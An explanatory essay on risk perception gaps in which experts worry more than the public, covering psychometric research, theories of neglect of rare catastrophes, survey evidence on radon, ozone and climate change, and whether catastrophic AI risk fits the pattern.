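# Hazards that alarm experts more than the public, and whether AI is one of them

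## What a reversed risk perception gap is and how it is measured

A risk perception gap is a difference between how dangerous specialists and the general public think a hazard is. Psychologists and risk analysts have studied such gaps since the 1970s, mostly in disputes over new technologies, where the public has usually been more worried than the specialists. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wrote in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that one of the most perplexing problems in risk analysis is why hazards that technical experts assess as fairly minor so often arouse strong public concern.

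A risk perception gap is *ordinary* when the public rates a hazard as more serious than experts do, and *reversed* when experts rate it as more serious than the public does. The usual candidates for a reversed gap are climate change, ozone depletion, antimicrobial resistance (microbes evolving until drugs no longer kill them) and pandemics. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) proposed that, as a general rule, the public worries more than experts about risks that people have lived through and remember, while experts worry more about rare catastrophes, from which nobody has had the chance to learn. Advanced AI is a newer, disputed candidate. It is an unfamiliar technology, as nuclear power once was, which suggests an ordinary gap, but some of the loudest warnings about it have come from people in the field.

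### The psychometric paradigm

The standard explanation of the ordinary gap comes from survey research called the psychometric paradigm, in which researchers ask people to rate many hazards on many qualities, then look for the qualities that tend to accompany high perceived risk. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) gave a list of 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power, to a group of experts and three lay groups: students, members of the League of Women Voters (a US civic organisation) and members of a service club. Each respondent gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the others in proportion, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky.

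The respondents also rated every item on nine qualities. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (2018) lists the nine that became standard: whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon the effect follows, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, how much a person can control it, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once, whether people have grown used to it or dread it, and how severe the consequences are.

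Many of these ratings overlap. People who called a risk voluntary, for instance, typically also called it well known and controllable. Factor analysis exploits the overlap. The researcher computes how strongly each pair of qualities correlates across the 30 hazards, and then looks for a weighted sum

F = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₉z₉

in which each z is a hazard's average rating on one quality, put on a common scale, and the weights w are those that make F account for as much of the variation among the hazards as possible. A further sum accounts for as much as possible of what remains. Rotating the two axes then ties each quality mainly to one of them. In *Rating the Risks* two sums were enough to represent all nine qualities, and they appeared to be the same two in every group, experts included. Each hazard thus becomes a point on a flat map.

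One axis of the map is *dread*, or how uncontrollable, catastrophic, involuntary and fatal a hazard feels to people. The other is *unknown risk*, or how new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood it feels. Later studies have repeatedly found a third factor, the number of people exposed.

The map was useful for prediction because lay people and experts judged risk differently. Lay judgements rose with dread and with the likelihood that a mishap would kill. Experts' judgements bore no relation to any of the nine qualities and instead followed the annual number of deaths. An expert who thinks in annual deaths will therefore rate a new technology as low risk, because it has killed few people. The public will rate it as high risk, because they have no experience of it, cannot easily observe its effects and may be able to imagine a disaster. Nuclear power was the model case,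 at or near the undesirable extreme on all the qualities. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) presented the research as a basis for anticipating public responses to hazards. For a new and frightening technology, the research pointed to an ordinary gap, with the public more alarmed than experts.

The same reasoning can also explain some ordinary reversed gaps. Experts rated surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than the lay groups did, presumably because these steadily kill or injure people without frightening them. Ozone depletion and antimicrobial resistance are harder to explain this way. They were new, hard to observe and slow to do harm, so they should have ranked high on unknown risk and worried the public.

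Researchers dispute how much the paradigm explains. Its near-perfect predictions were of group averages for 30 hazards, and averaging hides the variation between individuals. Sjoeberg (1998), in *Risk Perception*, reviewed the behavioural research and concluded that most theories of perceived risk explain a low or modest share of it, and that attitudes and moral values matter more than cognitive theorists had allowed. The method nevertheless remains the benchmark. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (2024) compared it with predictions from language data for 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence. The best combination of the newer methods was only about as accurate as the old one, though it captured emotional and frequency-related aspects of risk that the old one missed.

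### How the measure can change the sign

Saying that experts are "more worried" than the public requires a measure of worry, and at least four are in common use. An invented example shows how they can give different results. Suppose a solvent is seeping into groundwater, and a survey asks experts and the public the same questions about it.

| Measure | Public | Experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average seriousness, from 0 to 10 | 7.5 | 6.0 | ordinary |
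| Rank among ten hazards | 7th | 2nd | reversed |
| Median estimate of the chance that it kills 1,000 people within ten years | 10% | 2% | ordinary |
| Share who put it among the three hazards to tackle first | 5% | 60% | reversed |

Both groups in the example hold consistent views. The public rates nearly every hazard as serious, so its 7.5 for the solvent ranks only seventh, while the experts give lower ratings overall, so their 6.0 ranks second. Estimated probabilities are subject to what Bostrom (1997), in *Risk Perceptions*, calls compression: people's numerical estimates span too narrow a range, so they tend to overstate small frequencies and understate large ones. Judgments of priority for action also depend on considerations other than danger, such as what a remedy costs and whether it would work.

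The format in which people answer can also change the result greatly. In a 2023 public survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when respondents answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X". An expert median of 1 percent, for example, would be below the first figure and far above the second. A member of the institute's staff, commenting under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, guessed that the experts in the institute's own forecasting study were less susceptible to this effect because most of them had already formed views on the subject. If so, changing the format would shift the public's estimates but leave the experts' roughly the same.

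Rankings and priorities also depend on what else is on the list. Specialists usually rank a hazard against others in their own field, while opinion polls may ask the public to rank it against crime or the cost of living. A hazard can therefore rank near the top for specialists and near the bottom for the public even if both groups think it equally dangerous.

### Whose judgement, and of which outcome

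"Experts" may mean the people who build a technology, the researchers who study its safety, or professional risk assessors who work across many hazards. One reason these groups may differ is that people who think a technology is dangerous are less likely to build it for a living and more likely to study how it fails. Surveys of builders and surveys of safety researchers therefore both sample people who chose their work partly because of their views on the risk.

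Older disputes support this, at least for employers and disciplines. Bostrom cites work by Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith in which life scientists judged nuclear power and radioactive waste riskier than other scientists did, and scientists in universities saw more risk than those working as business consultants. In *Intuitive toxicology* (1992), Neil, Malmfors and Slovic found large differences between toxicologists and laypeople, but also among toxicologists in industry, academia and government. The choice of experts is especially open for AI. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the institute recruited 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects, for its 2022 tournament on existential and catastrophic risks. Either group could serve as the expert side of a gap.

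Whether radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, shows a reversed gap depends on which experts are consulted. In 1987 experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency placed indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of 31 environmental problems, while the public placed indoor air pollution much lower in Roper polls from about the same time, which is a reversed gap. But CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018) describes a 1994 study in which specialists in nuclear waste and ionizing radiation rated radon as high as the public did, so there was no gap. The agency's experts ranked problems, whereas the radiation specialists rated them, so the measure may account for some of the difference.

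A gap that persists when different experts are surveyed may still have little to do with expertise. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine empirical studies then available and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones the experts differed from the public in social and demographic traits that are themselves associated with risk judgements. Sex and age are likely examples, since women and younger scientists are more cautious about risk than their colleagues, according to an interview with Barke that Bostrom cites. A sound comparison would match the two groups on such traits, or adjust for them, before attributing the gap to knowledge.

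The gap between expert and public perceptions of radiation risk depends on the source of the radiation. Surveys show that the public rates nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks, and medical X-rays and radon as much lower ones. According to Slovic (2012), in *The perception gap*, most radiation experts rate nuclear power and waste lower than the public does, and X-rays and radon higher. A question about whether experts worry more than the public about radiation therefore has to name a source to get a usable answer.

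"Risk from AI" is just as ambiguous. It can mean *catastrophic AI risk*, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control, or *present-day AI harms*, such as job loss, bias, fraud, misinformation and intrusions by AI agents. If a survey leaves the phrase undefined, a safety researcher may answer about extinction and a translator about next year's income, so comparing their answers would not show whether they perceive the same risk differently. Answers also depend on whether the question is about society or the respondent personally, because people tend to think they are safer than others.

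### What a gap says about who is right

A gap in either direction does not show who is right, since experts, the public or both may be mistaken. Experts have advantages, above all their knowledge of frequencies and causal mechanisms, and Bostrom grants that these often make their predictions much more reliable than uninformed judgement. But few studies have tested their accuracy directly. In *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) found only one earlier study that had checked expert and lay estimates of risk against the facts. In that study, 15 experts came closer than laypeople to the true annual death rates. Wright and colleagues then compared insurance underwriters with university students and found that both groups ranked lethal events by likelihood quite well. There are no death rates against which to check estimates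 for a catastrophe that has never happened.

*Understanding Hazards and Risks*, a chapter of a US National Research Council report on risk communication, points out that experts and the public can also disagree about risk when they agree on the facts. Suppose that one hazard kills 100 people every year, and that another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 500,000. The first is twice as bad by expected deaths, at 100 a year against 50, but the second is 5,000 times as bad by its worst case. People who judge risk by expected deaths will rank the two hazards in the opposite order from people who judge it by the worst case, and more data will not settle the disagreement because they mean different things by "risk".

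### Four claims about reversed-gap hazards

Reversed-gap hazards supposedly share a profile of four features, all of which concern the hazards themselves. *Risk Perception* (Siegrist and Árvai, 2020) sorts four decades of research into three perspectives, including the characteristics of hazards and the characteristics of the people who perceive them. The profile would fail as a whole if dread technologies, which the public feared more than experts did, had the four features as often as reversed-gap hazards do. Each feature can also fail separately.

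*Specialist origin* means that concern begins with researchers and reaches the public through them. Evidence against it would include complaints from residents or patients before any scientist took an interest, a protest movement that experts at first dismissed, or polls showing widespread worry before the first scientific warnings.

*Invisibility* means that people cannot perceive the hazard, or trace a harm to it, without instruments or statistics. It cannot explain a reversed gap for a particular hazard if people can point to the hazard's effects in their own lives and correctly identify the cause. The explanation also has a more general problem, because psychometric studies have found that unobservable risks make people uneasy. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* says that a hazard that is hard to understand frightens people, and more so when it is invisible. Radiation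 from a reactor is invisible, yet nuclear power showed the ordinary gap, with the public more alarmed than experts. Invisibility can therefore produce a reversed gap only in combination with other features, if at all.

In this profile, a hazard has *diffuse and delayed victims* if its harm falls on many people whom nobody can name in advance, long after the cause. A hazard whose victims could be identified within days would lack this feature. The claim that the feature matters would be weaker if a gap stayed reversed after a sudden disaster with victims everyone could identify, or if hazards with diffuse and delayed victims usually produced ordinary gaps.

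The last feature, *agreement without priority*, means that most people say the hazard is serious when asked, but few rank it among the issues that matter most. A hazard lacks this feature if most people deny that it is serious or rank it near the top. Testing for it takes two kinds of question. A direct question about a named hazard measures agreement. *Salience*, meaning how readily an issue comes to mind and how high it ranks against other issues, needs a ranking or an open question. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, favours open questions for finding out what people think of unprompted, because they prevent respondents from choosing a risk they had never considered. The choice of how to measure the gap also affects the test. If the gap is measured by priority for action, low public priority is already half of what "reversed" means, so finding it in every reversed case proves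 nothing. If the gap is measured by rated seriousness, widespread agreement that the hazard is serious raises the public's score towards the experts' and makes a reversed gap harder to find.

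## Theories of why some hazards alarm specialists first

The psychometric paradigm explains why the public may fear hazards that experts consider minor. Explaining why people stay calm about a danger that worries specialists requires a different kind of theory. Most of the proposed theories attribute this calm to memory and emotion, though one assumes that everyone involved is rational.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

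In a tragedy of the commons, people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each of them gains by taking more. Societies can learn from experience to prevent this, because catches shrink before the fish are gone. Wiener uses "tragedy of the uncommons" for the neglect of catastrophes that are too rare to learn from. Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, had already applied the phrase to the disasters in Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe*, including asteroid strikes and engineered pathogens. Such disasters may give no warning in time to act.

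In *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, Wiener (2010) sketched a graph of concern against probability, with one curve for experts and one for the public. In the graph, experts worry more than the public about frequent, familiar risks and about the rarest ones. Between these extremes, the public worries more about unusual risks that a crisis has brought to mind. The graph illustrates a hypothesis and does not plot survey data.

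Wiener attributes the neglect of such risks to what he calls unavailability, mass numbing and underdeterrence. Unavailability is the reverse of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily an example comes to mind. When people cannot recall an example, they think the event unlikely or do not think of it at all.

Mass numbing, also called compassion fade, means that concern about a catastrophe eventually falls as the number of deaths grows. It happens because people feel for an individual victim and cannot scale that feeling up to millions. *Interplanetary Risk Regulation*, an essay on the law of outer space, gives an example from 1969. Health agencies and scientists had persuaded NASA to quarantine the Apollo 11 astronauts in case they brought back lunar microbes. After splashdown the sea was rough and the capsule was heating up, so the recovery team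 opened the hatch and let its air out. According to the essay, this decision put three celebrated men ahead of protecting everyone else from a tiny chance of catastrophe. However, the people who broke the quarantine worked for the programme, so the example does not show that specialists are less prone to numbing than the public.

Underdeterrence is a theory about the people who create a risk. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most $10 million. It may not expect to pay even that, since the catastrophe could also destroy the courts and insurers. This would explain why companies take too few precautions, but not why the public worries less than experts, because a company can be aware of a danger and still lack a reason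 to prevent it.

Wiener's 2010 list of possible "uncommons" included global financial collapse, extreme climate change, pandemics, bioterrorism, asteroids, contamination from space and the creation of a black hole or of exotic matter called a strangelet, but not AI. Wiener and Rowell (2025) later looked to climate policy for lessons about AI that would match human abilities across most intellectual work, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*.

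The list also shows that the theory does not cover every reversed gap. It includes the extreme "tail" of climate change, which may never happen, whereas ordinary warming is gradual and already under way. Antimicrobial resistance is also gradual, and it harms patients every year. In his 2005 review, Wiener argued that societies often handle gradual problems well because they receive signals and can adjust. On that view, the public should find it easier to learn about slow hazards, so their reversed gaps need another explanation.

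### Experience and description

The psychologists Elke Weber and Ralph Hertwig have studied the difference between learning about a risk from experience, by living through a series of outcomes, and from description, by reading or hearing the odds. The two can lead to different choices even when the odds are identical. This distinction makes the idea of unavailability more precise.

A calculation shows how little experience can teach about a rare event. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance of 30 years without one is

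0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

If each of many separate valleys has a 1 percent chance of flooding each year, about 74 percent of residents will not see a flood in 30 years, but the other 26 percent can tell them about it. A global disaster affects everyone at once, so at the same annual chance, there is a 74 percent probability that nobody has seen one in the past 30 years. If the annual chance is 0.1 percent, that probability rises to 97 percent.

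Thirty years without a disaster are also weak evidence of safety. Suppose someone thinks the annual chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.1 percent. After those 30 years, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the higher figure only from 50 to about 43 percent. A person who judges by memory may treat the same 30 years as proof that the danger is negligible.

In 2004 Hertwig, Weber, Greg Barron and Ido Erev tested the two kinds of learning with simple gambles. Some participants read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. Others pressed buttons and watched outcomes appear until they felt ready to choose. Participants who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes mattered more than their probability warranted, while those who sampled chose as if rare outcomes mattered less, partly because small samples often miss them. If each draw has a 10 percent chance of a loss,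 someone who draws seven times has a 48 percent chance of seeing no loss.

Weber applied the distinction to climate change in 2006. Scientists know the risk from data and models, while most other people rely on scientists' descriptions and their own experience of the weather. She argued that personal experience usually has more influence because it evokes more emotion, and that it had so far given most people little reason for alarm. *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (Arithmetic of Compassion, 2019) extends the point to human extinction, arguing that people rely on emotional memories to judge risks and nobody has one of extinction.

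One weakness of the extension is that experts have not experienced extinction either, so both they and the public depend entirely on description. In the gambling experiment, description led people to give rare events too much weight, so the finding could imply that readers of extinction warnings will be too worried rather than too calm. To predict a reversed gap, the theory needs a further assumption, such as that the public treats decades of ordinary life as relevant experience, or that specialists spend so much time with their models that a described danger comes to feel real to them.

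### What upsets people

In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, Peter Sandman (2016) divides a risk into hazard, meaning how much harm it is likely to do, and outrage, meaning how much it upsets people. Outrage includes fear as well as anger. It is higher when a risk is involuntary, unfair, exotic, memorable or under somebody else's control, and when people distrust the source of information about it. If hazard means the experts' assessment, experts are more alarmed than the public when hazard is high and outrage is low, and less alarmed in the more usual case of low hazard and high outrage.

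Many of the outrage factors resemble the qualities that make up dread and unknown risk. Sandman, a risk communication consultant, says that in his experience people usually judge a risk to be serious because they are upset about it, and seldom the reverse. If he is right, teaching people the statistics will do little to close a gap between experts and the public, whichever group is more alarmed.

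His essay discusses mass extinction events, among which he includes an AI takeover. On three outrage factors he expects people to worry more about such events than about car crashes, because they are catastrophic, exotic and memorable. He then gives five reasons why people nevertheless do so little about them:

- Some people find the fear unbearable and go into denial.
- Others feel that nothing can be done. A driver can wear a seat belt or slow down, but few people could say how to make an AI takeover less likely.
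- Nobody feels personally responsible for preventing the event.
- People round an extremely small probability down to zero.
- The precautions may upset people more than the danger does, especially if they would have to give up something they value. Sandman suggests that the expected benefits of AI make people reluctant to consider the risk of a takeover.

Sandman does not say how to weigh the five reasons against the three factors. He thinks that, other things being equal, people are more likely to overreact than underreact to an unlikely catastrophe, and most of his clients with such risks have wanted help calming people down. He treats extinction as a special case. His evidence comes mainly from decades of consulting, supplemented by psychological research. Denial is also hard to test, because someone in denial and someone who is unconcerned may give the same answer to a survey.

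Daniel Gilbert, a psychologist at Harvard, offered an evolutionary explanation in a 2006 newspaper essay about climate change. He argued that the human brain responds most strongly to threats that are intentional, morally offensive, close at hand and abrupt. Terrorism fits this description well, but climate change fits it badly because it is slow and nobody intends it.

Gilbert's and Wiener's accounts make different predictions about a hazard such as an unprecedented terrorist plot. Wiener's suggests that people would neglect it because they have no similar event to recall, while Gilbert's suggests that it would alarm them because it has an enemy behind it. For AI, Gilbert's prediction depends on the hazard. A machine that seems to want to harm people would have the first of his four qualities, and a criminal's use of AI to attack a city could have all four. A gradual transfer of decisions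 from people to machines might have none.

### Why rational people might ignore a warning

The preceding theories attribute neglect largely to how human minds work. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) shows that neglect can also arise among people who reason correctly. Colo models a "public bad", a harm that everyone contributes to and suffers from, such as greenhouse gas emissions. An expert who knows more about the damage advises the contributors before they decide what to do. Colo assumes that the contributors cannot verify the advice and that the expert cares only about the welfare of society as a whole.

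The expert's good intentions are the source of the difficulty. A simplified example, with invented payoffs, shows why. Suppose n people each choose an amount x to emit. Emitting x brings a person a private benefit of x − x²/2, and every unit emitted by anyone costs each of the n people an amount d. A self-interested person counts only their own share of the damage and chooses

x = 1 − d

The choice that is best for the group counts everyone's share:

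x = 1 − nd

With ten contributors and d = 0.02, each emits 0.98, but 0.80 would be best for the group. The expert could get them to emit 0.80 by persuading them that d is 0.20, ten times its true value. The contributors know the expert has this incentive, so they cannot simply believe a report of 0.20. As the number of contributors grows, a benevolent expert would want to exaggerate more, and the contributors can learn less from what the expert says.

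In his more general model, Colo proves that no information passes from the expert to the contributors in equilibrium when there are many contributors or when the damage is not severe. The contributors then disregard the scientific reports and act on their prior beliefs, even if the expert is right about the danger.

The model assumes that the expert's advice cannot be verified and that contributors are selfish and numerous. Real advice can usually be checked at least in part, because scientists publish their data and methods, and some warnings come true on a small scale before they come true on a large one. People who cared about one another would want what the expert wants. The assumption of large numbers may not hold for AI, because the contributors to catastrophic AI risk are mainly the few companies that develop it.

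### Which of the four features each theory predicts

The theories support different parts of the proposed profile of reversed-gap hazards.

| Theory | Specialist origin | Invisibility | Diffuse and delayed victims | Agreement without priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailability (Wiener) | Yes, if specialists learn from records and models | No; the event is rare but may be obvious when it happens | Delay only | Low priority, but not necessarily agreement |
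| Mass numbing (Wiener) | No | No | Large numbers of victims, but not delay | Yes |
| Underdeterrence (Wiener) | No | No | No | No |
| Hazard and outrage (Sandman) | No | No | Anonymous, scattered victims | Yes, if people feel powerless |
| Gilbert's account | No | Partly; slow changes escape notice | Delay only | Yes |
| Ignored warnings (Colo) | Assumed | Assumed, in that people cannot check the advice | Shared harm, but not delay | No; people keep their earlier beliefs |

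None of the theories predicts all four features. More of them explain agreement without priority than any other feature, since a person can accept that a danger is real and still feel little about it, or feel unable to act. Colo's model is the exception, because if people learn nothing from a warning, it cannot bring them to agree with the experts. A poll could help decide between these explanations by asking people whether they believe the warning as well as how highly they rank the issue.

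Invisibility is the explanation with the least support. An asteroid strike would be impossible to miss, yet Wiener treats it as a typical case because it is so rare. Rarity and invisibility both keep a hazard out of people's experience, but instruments can reveal an invisible hazard such as radon, while they can't give people memories of an event that has not happened.

### Opposite predictions for AI

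The psychometric paradigm and the theory of the uncommons lead to opposite predictions about how the public will react to catastrophic AI risk. Under the psychometric paradigm, dread and unknown risk should both be high, because the technology is new and hard to understand and the imagined catastrophe is involuntary and fatal. That points to the ordinary gap, in which the public is more alarmed than experts. The theory of the uncommons points to experts being more alarmed, because nobody has lived through such a catastrophe. In his 2005 review, Wiener acknowledged that findings by Slovic, Weber and others complicate the claim that people disregard unlikely disasters, because people sometimes overstate risks that are rare and dreaded.

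Zeckhauser and Sunstein, an economist and a legal scholar, suggest how to reconcile the two. People may overreact to a risk if they can recall relevant events, but they take it too lightly if they can't, which Zeckhauser and Sunstein call unavailability bias. With AI, it is hard to decide which events are relevant. Someone who has read about a fraud committed with a cloned voice may see it as a first sign of a larger danger or as just another crime. Films about hostile machines may not supply the missing example either, since Wiener thought that Hollywood films about asteroid collisions made such disasters seem silly to the public.

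Wiener's argument is also hard to apply to AI because it concerns events of extremely low probability, while some AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe much higher. The yearly risk could still be low if the total is spread over many years. At a constant rate, a 10 percent chance over 75 years is about 0.14 percent a year, and the chance of 30 years without a catastrophe is 96 percent. But a constant rate poorly describes a technology that is changing quickly. Years without a catastrophe before a dangerous system exists are no evidence about what will happen once it does, so the public's experience may be even less informative for AI than it is for asteroids.

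*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports tests of how 1,063 people responded to such warnings. Messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people. This result fits unavailability, because most people have worried about work or a child. It fits Sandman's account equally well, because people who think nothing can prevent extinction have no reason to mobilise against it. The tests were about moving people to act, so they do not show that respondents thought extinction was the smaller danger.

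### Were the theories fitted to known cases?

One objection is that these theorists started with hazards people had already neglected and then looked for reasons, so their explanations would fit those hazards whether or not they were true. Wiener raised a similar objection to Jared Diamond's *Collapse*, a book about societies that destroyed themselves. He argued that Diamond chose mostly failures and so could not test which factors separated them from successes. Wiener's own list of "uncommons" has the same weakness because it includes no rare catastrophes that the public did worry about.

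Nuclear war would belong in such a group. *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* names a large-scale nuclear war alongside pandemics and asteroid collisions as a threat to civilisation. No such war has happened, so the theory predicts that people would neglect the danger. Yet the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, in which Sandman took part, campaigned against it, and he recalls that much of the movement's audience agreed the arms race posed a sizable risk. A defender of the theory can answer that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made nuclear war easy to imagine. That may be true, but the idea of availability is flexible enough to fit any result if a defender can decide whether an event was available after seeing whether people worried. To test the theory, researchers would have to establish what comes to people's minds before measuring how worried they are.

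The objection has less force against some of the other work. Hertwig and his colleagues used gambles unrelated to known hazards, and Colo derived his result from stated assumptions, although he set out to explain a failure he took to be general. AI is also a fairer test of Wiener's hypothesis than his original examples, because his 2010 graph did not include AI.

*Uncertain but inevitable* observes that governments remain poorly prepared for rare disasters that expert communities have long recognised. But governments may neglect a danger that voters take seriously, so poor preparation does not show that the public is less worried than experts. When experts are more worried, the cause may lie with the experts. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* points out that people who study existential risks tend to be most concerned about the ones that are hardest to analyse, ranking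 engineered pandemics, for example, above nuclear war and climate change. Initial alarm is reasonable for many hazards, but it is easier to check, and perhaps to dismiss, when the hazard is well understood.

Sandman describes how an expert estimate of this kind can go wrong. In 2016 the Global Priorities Project, a research group, published a report claiming that a typical person was more than five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a road accident. The claim rested on a 0.1 percent annual chance of extinction taken from the Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change. The review had used that figure only as a modelling assumption, and the group published a correction after a critic pointed this out. Few readers could have noticed the mistake from their own experience, though they might have noticed one in a claim about car crashes.

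## Surveys that ask experts and the public about the same hazards

The most direct way to measure a risk perception gap is to ask experts and the public about the same list of hazards. These surveys usually find that the public is more worried about most of the hazards and experts are more worried about a few. The hazards that worry experts more are often everyday sources of illness, such as cigarettes and household radon, and seldom the rare catastrophes that Wiener had in mind.

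### Thirty hazards in order of risk

The expert group in *Rating the Risks* had 15 professional risk assessors, and the League of Women Voters group had 40 members. The League ranked nuclear power first among the 30 hazards, while the experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays 7th, while the League ranked them 22nd. The experts also thought electric power riskier than the lay groups did, and police work and mountain climbing much less risky.

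The size of the gap between experts and the public depends on which members of the public take part. The students in the study also ranked nuclear power first, but the service club members ranked it eighth, 12 places above the experts' ranking. Forty League members and the members of one club are not a representative sample of a country, and the 15 risk assessors may not be representative of their profession.

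If experts rank some hazards lower than the public does, they must rank others higher, even if they think every hazard on the list is less dangerous than the public does. The ranks of 30 hazards always add up to 465, so if the experts put nuclear power 19 places lower than the League did, they had to put the other hazards a net 19 places higher.

The numerical ratings do not solve this problem. Respondents rated each hazard relative to the one they thought least risky, so two people who both gave X-rays a 50 agreed only that X-rays were five times as risky as their own safest item. A higher rating from the experts could mean that they thought X-rays more dangerous than the League members did, or that they thought the safest items safer.

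The evidence that people's estimates were high in absolute terms is better for nuclear power, because the researchers also asked about deaths. They multiplied each respondent's estimate for an average year by how many times worse the respondent thought a disastrous year would be. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, an official US assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers. It put the odds of such an accident in the following year at about 1 in 2 million.

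### The EPA's priorities and a 1990 poll

About 75 senior managers and staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared 31 environmental problems for the agency's 1987 report *Unfinished Business*. They considered cancer, other illnesses, ecological damage and losses of welfare, such as poorer visibility. Leslie Roberts reported in "Counting On Science At EPA" (*Science*, 1990) that they had poor data and often relied on professional judgement. They claimed to know that the second problem on their list was worse than the thirteenth, but not that it was worse than the third.

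The agency compared its results with opinion polls. According to a summary in the campaign newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, the polls showed high public concern about chemical waste and accidents at chemical plants, medium concern about workers' exposure to chemicals, and low concern about indoor air pollution and global warming. The experts had put radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top.

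The EPA then asked its Science Advisory Board to check this work. The board's committee of 39 scientists, engineers and managers found much to criticise, including the list of problems, which mixed pollutants with their sources and with the people exposed to them. Its report, EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), did not rank the problems again. One subcommittee sorted ecological problems into high, medium and low risk, and put four in the high group: habitat destruction, loss of species, ozone depletion and climate change. Another found the evidence of high risk firmest for four health problems: outdoor air pollution, workers' exposure to chemicals, indoor pollution and contaminated drinking water.

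A textbook table, *Comparing perceptions of risk*, compares the board's priorities with a US poll from March 1990. The figures below are the percentages of respondents who called each problem "very serious".

| Problem | Judgement of the EPA's experts | Public, "very serious" |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Relatively low risk (1987) | 66% |
| Ozone depletion | High ecological risk | 60% |
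| Oil spills | Low ecological risk | 60% |
| Climate change | High ecological risk | 48% |
| Drinking water | High health risk | 46% |
| Habitat change | High ecological risk | 42% |
| Indoor air pollution | High health risk | 22% |
| Radon | High health risk, as part of indoor pollution | 17% |

Experts considered ozone depletion a priority, and the public already agreed. Only hazardous waste and industrial water pollution, at 63 percent, alarmed more people. Similarly, 56 percent of respondents to a British poll in May 1989 were "very worried" about the ozone layer. Ozone depletion is invisible, its harm is slow and widespread, and scientists were the first to warn of it, so it has at least three of the four features proposed for reversed-gap hazards. The public was worried by 1990 despite these features. The polls cannot show whether a reversed gap existed earlier, before the warnings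 had spread for years.

Radon was a true reversal. The board had classed indoor air pollution, including radon, as a high risk, but of the 16 problems with a US percentage in the table, radon had the lowest and indoor air pollution the second lowest.

Ignorance probably explains some of the public's calm about radon. Bostrom cites a survey published in 1993 in which 39 percent of people in Georgia had not heard of radon, including 31 percent of white residents and 60 percent of others. If the same 39 percent applied to the national poll, and nobody who was unaware of radon called it very serious, the 17 percent who did would be about 28 percent of those who had heard of it. That is still far below the figure for ozone, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Some people who knew of radon believed that it came mainly from industrial or mining waste, when most exposure comes from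 gas seeping out of the soil.

Radon also fits only part of the profile of a reversed-gap hazard. It is invisible and specialists discovered the danger, but only about one person in six gave the strongest answer in the poll, so the poll does not show widespread agreement that radon is serious. More people may have called it "somewhat serious", which would be weaker agreement.

Climate change lies between ozone and radon. Roberts wrote that radon and climate change were at the top of the EPA's list but near the bottom in the public's view. This was roughly true by rank, since climate change came 12th of the 16 problems. But nearly half the public called it very serious, which put it only 18 percentage points below hazardous waste sites, the top-ranked problem, and 31 points above radon. Describing both as "near the bottom" hides how many more people took climate change seriously.

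The experts and the public were also answering different questions. In 1987 the EPA's staff judged only the risk that remained after existing controls. Hazardous waste sites may have ranked low partly because the government was already spending billions to clean them up. A poll respondent who called the sites very serious may have been thinking of the danger without the cleanup, or of the harm already done. The two groups could therefore have agreed on the facts about hazardous waste and still given different answers.

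The board also thought that slow, global problems such as ozone depletion or climate change deserved a high rating, partly because they could harm nearly the whole world's population for generations. It wanted some such problems treated as high risk even where the data were incomplete, because waiting could turn out worse than acting unnecessarily. According to the theories of neglect, diffuse and delayed harm can produce a reversed gap by lowering the public's concern, but the board's reasoning suggests that it could also do so by raising the experts' concern. A survey that measures only the difference between public and expert concern cannot separate these effects.

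### Both kinds of gap in one survey

*Expert vs. public perception of population health risks in Canada* (Krewski, Turner and colleagues, 2012) compares two surveys from 2004 in which experts and the Canadian public rated 30 health hazards. The experts were 75 physicians and 50 toxicologists. Both surveys used a four-point scale, from 1 (almost no health risk) to 4 (high risk), so the results show how risky each group considered the hazards as well as how it ranked them.

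The public gave higher ratings overall, with an average of 3.02 compared with 2.68 for experts. Experts gave significantly higher ratings to only five hazards: cigarette smoking, obesity, physical inactivity, poverty and natural health products. For another five, including flu epidemics and prescription drugs, the difference was not significant. The public gave significantly higher ratings to the remaining 20, including pesticides, nuclear power plants and genetically modified foods.

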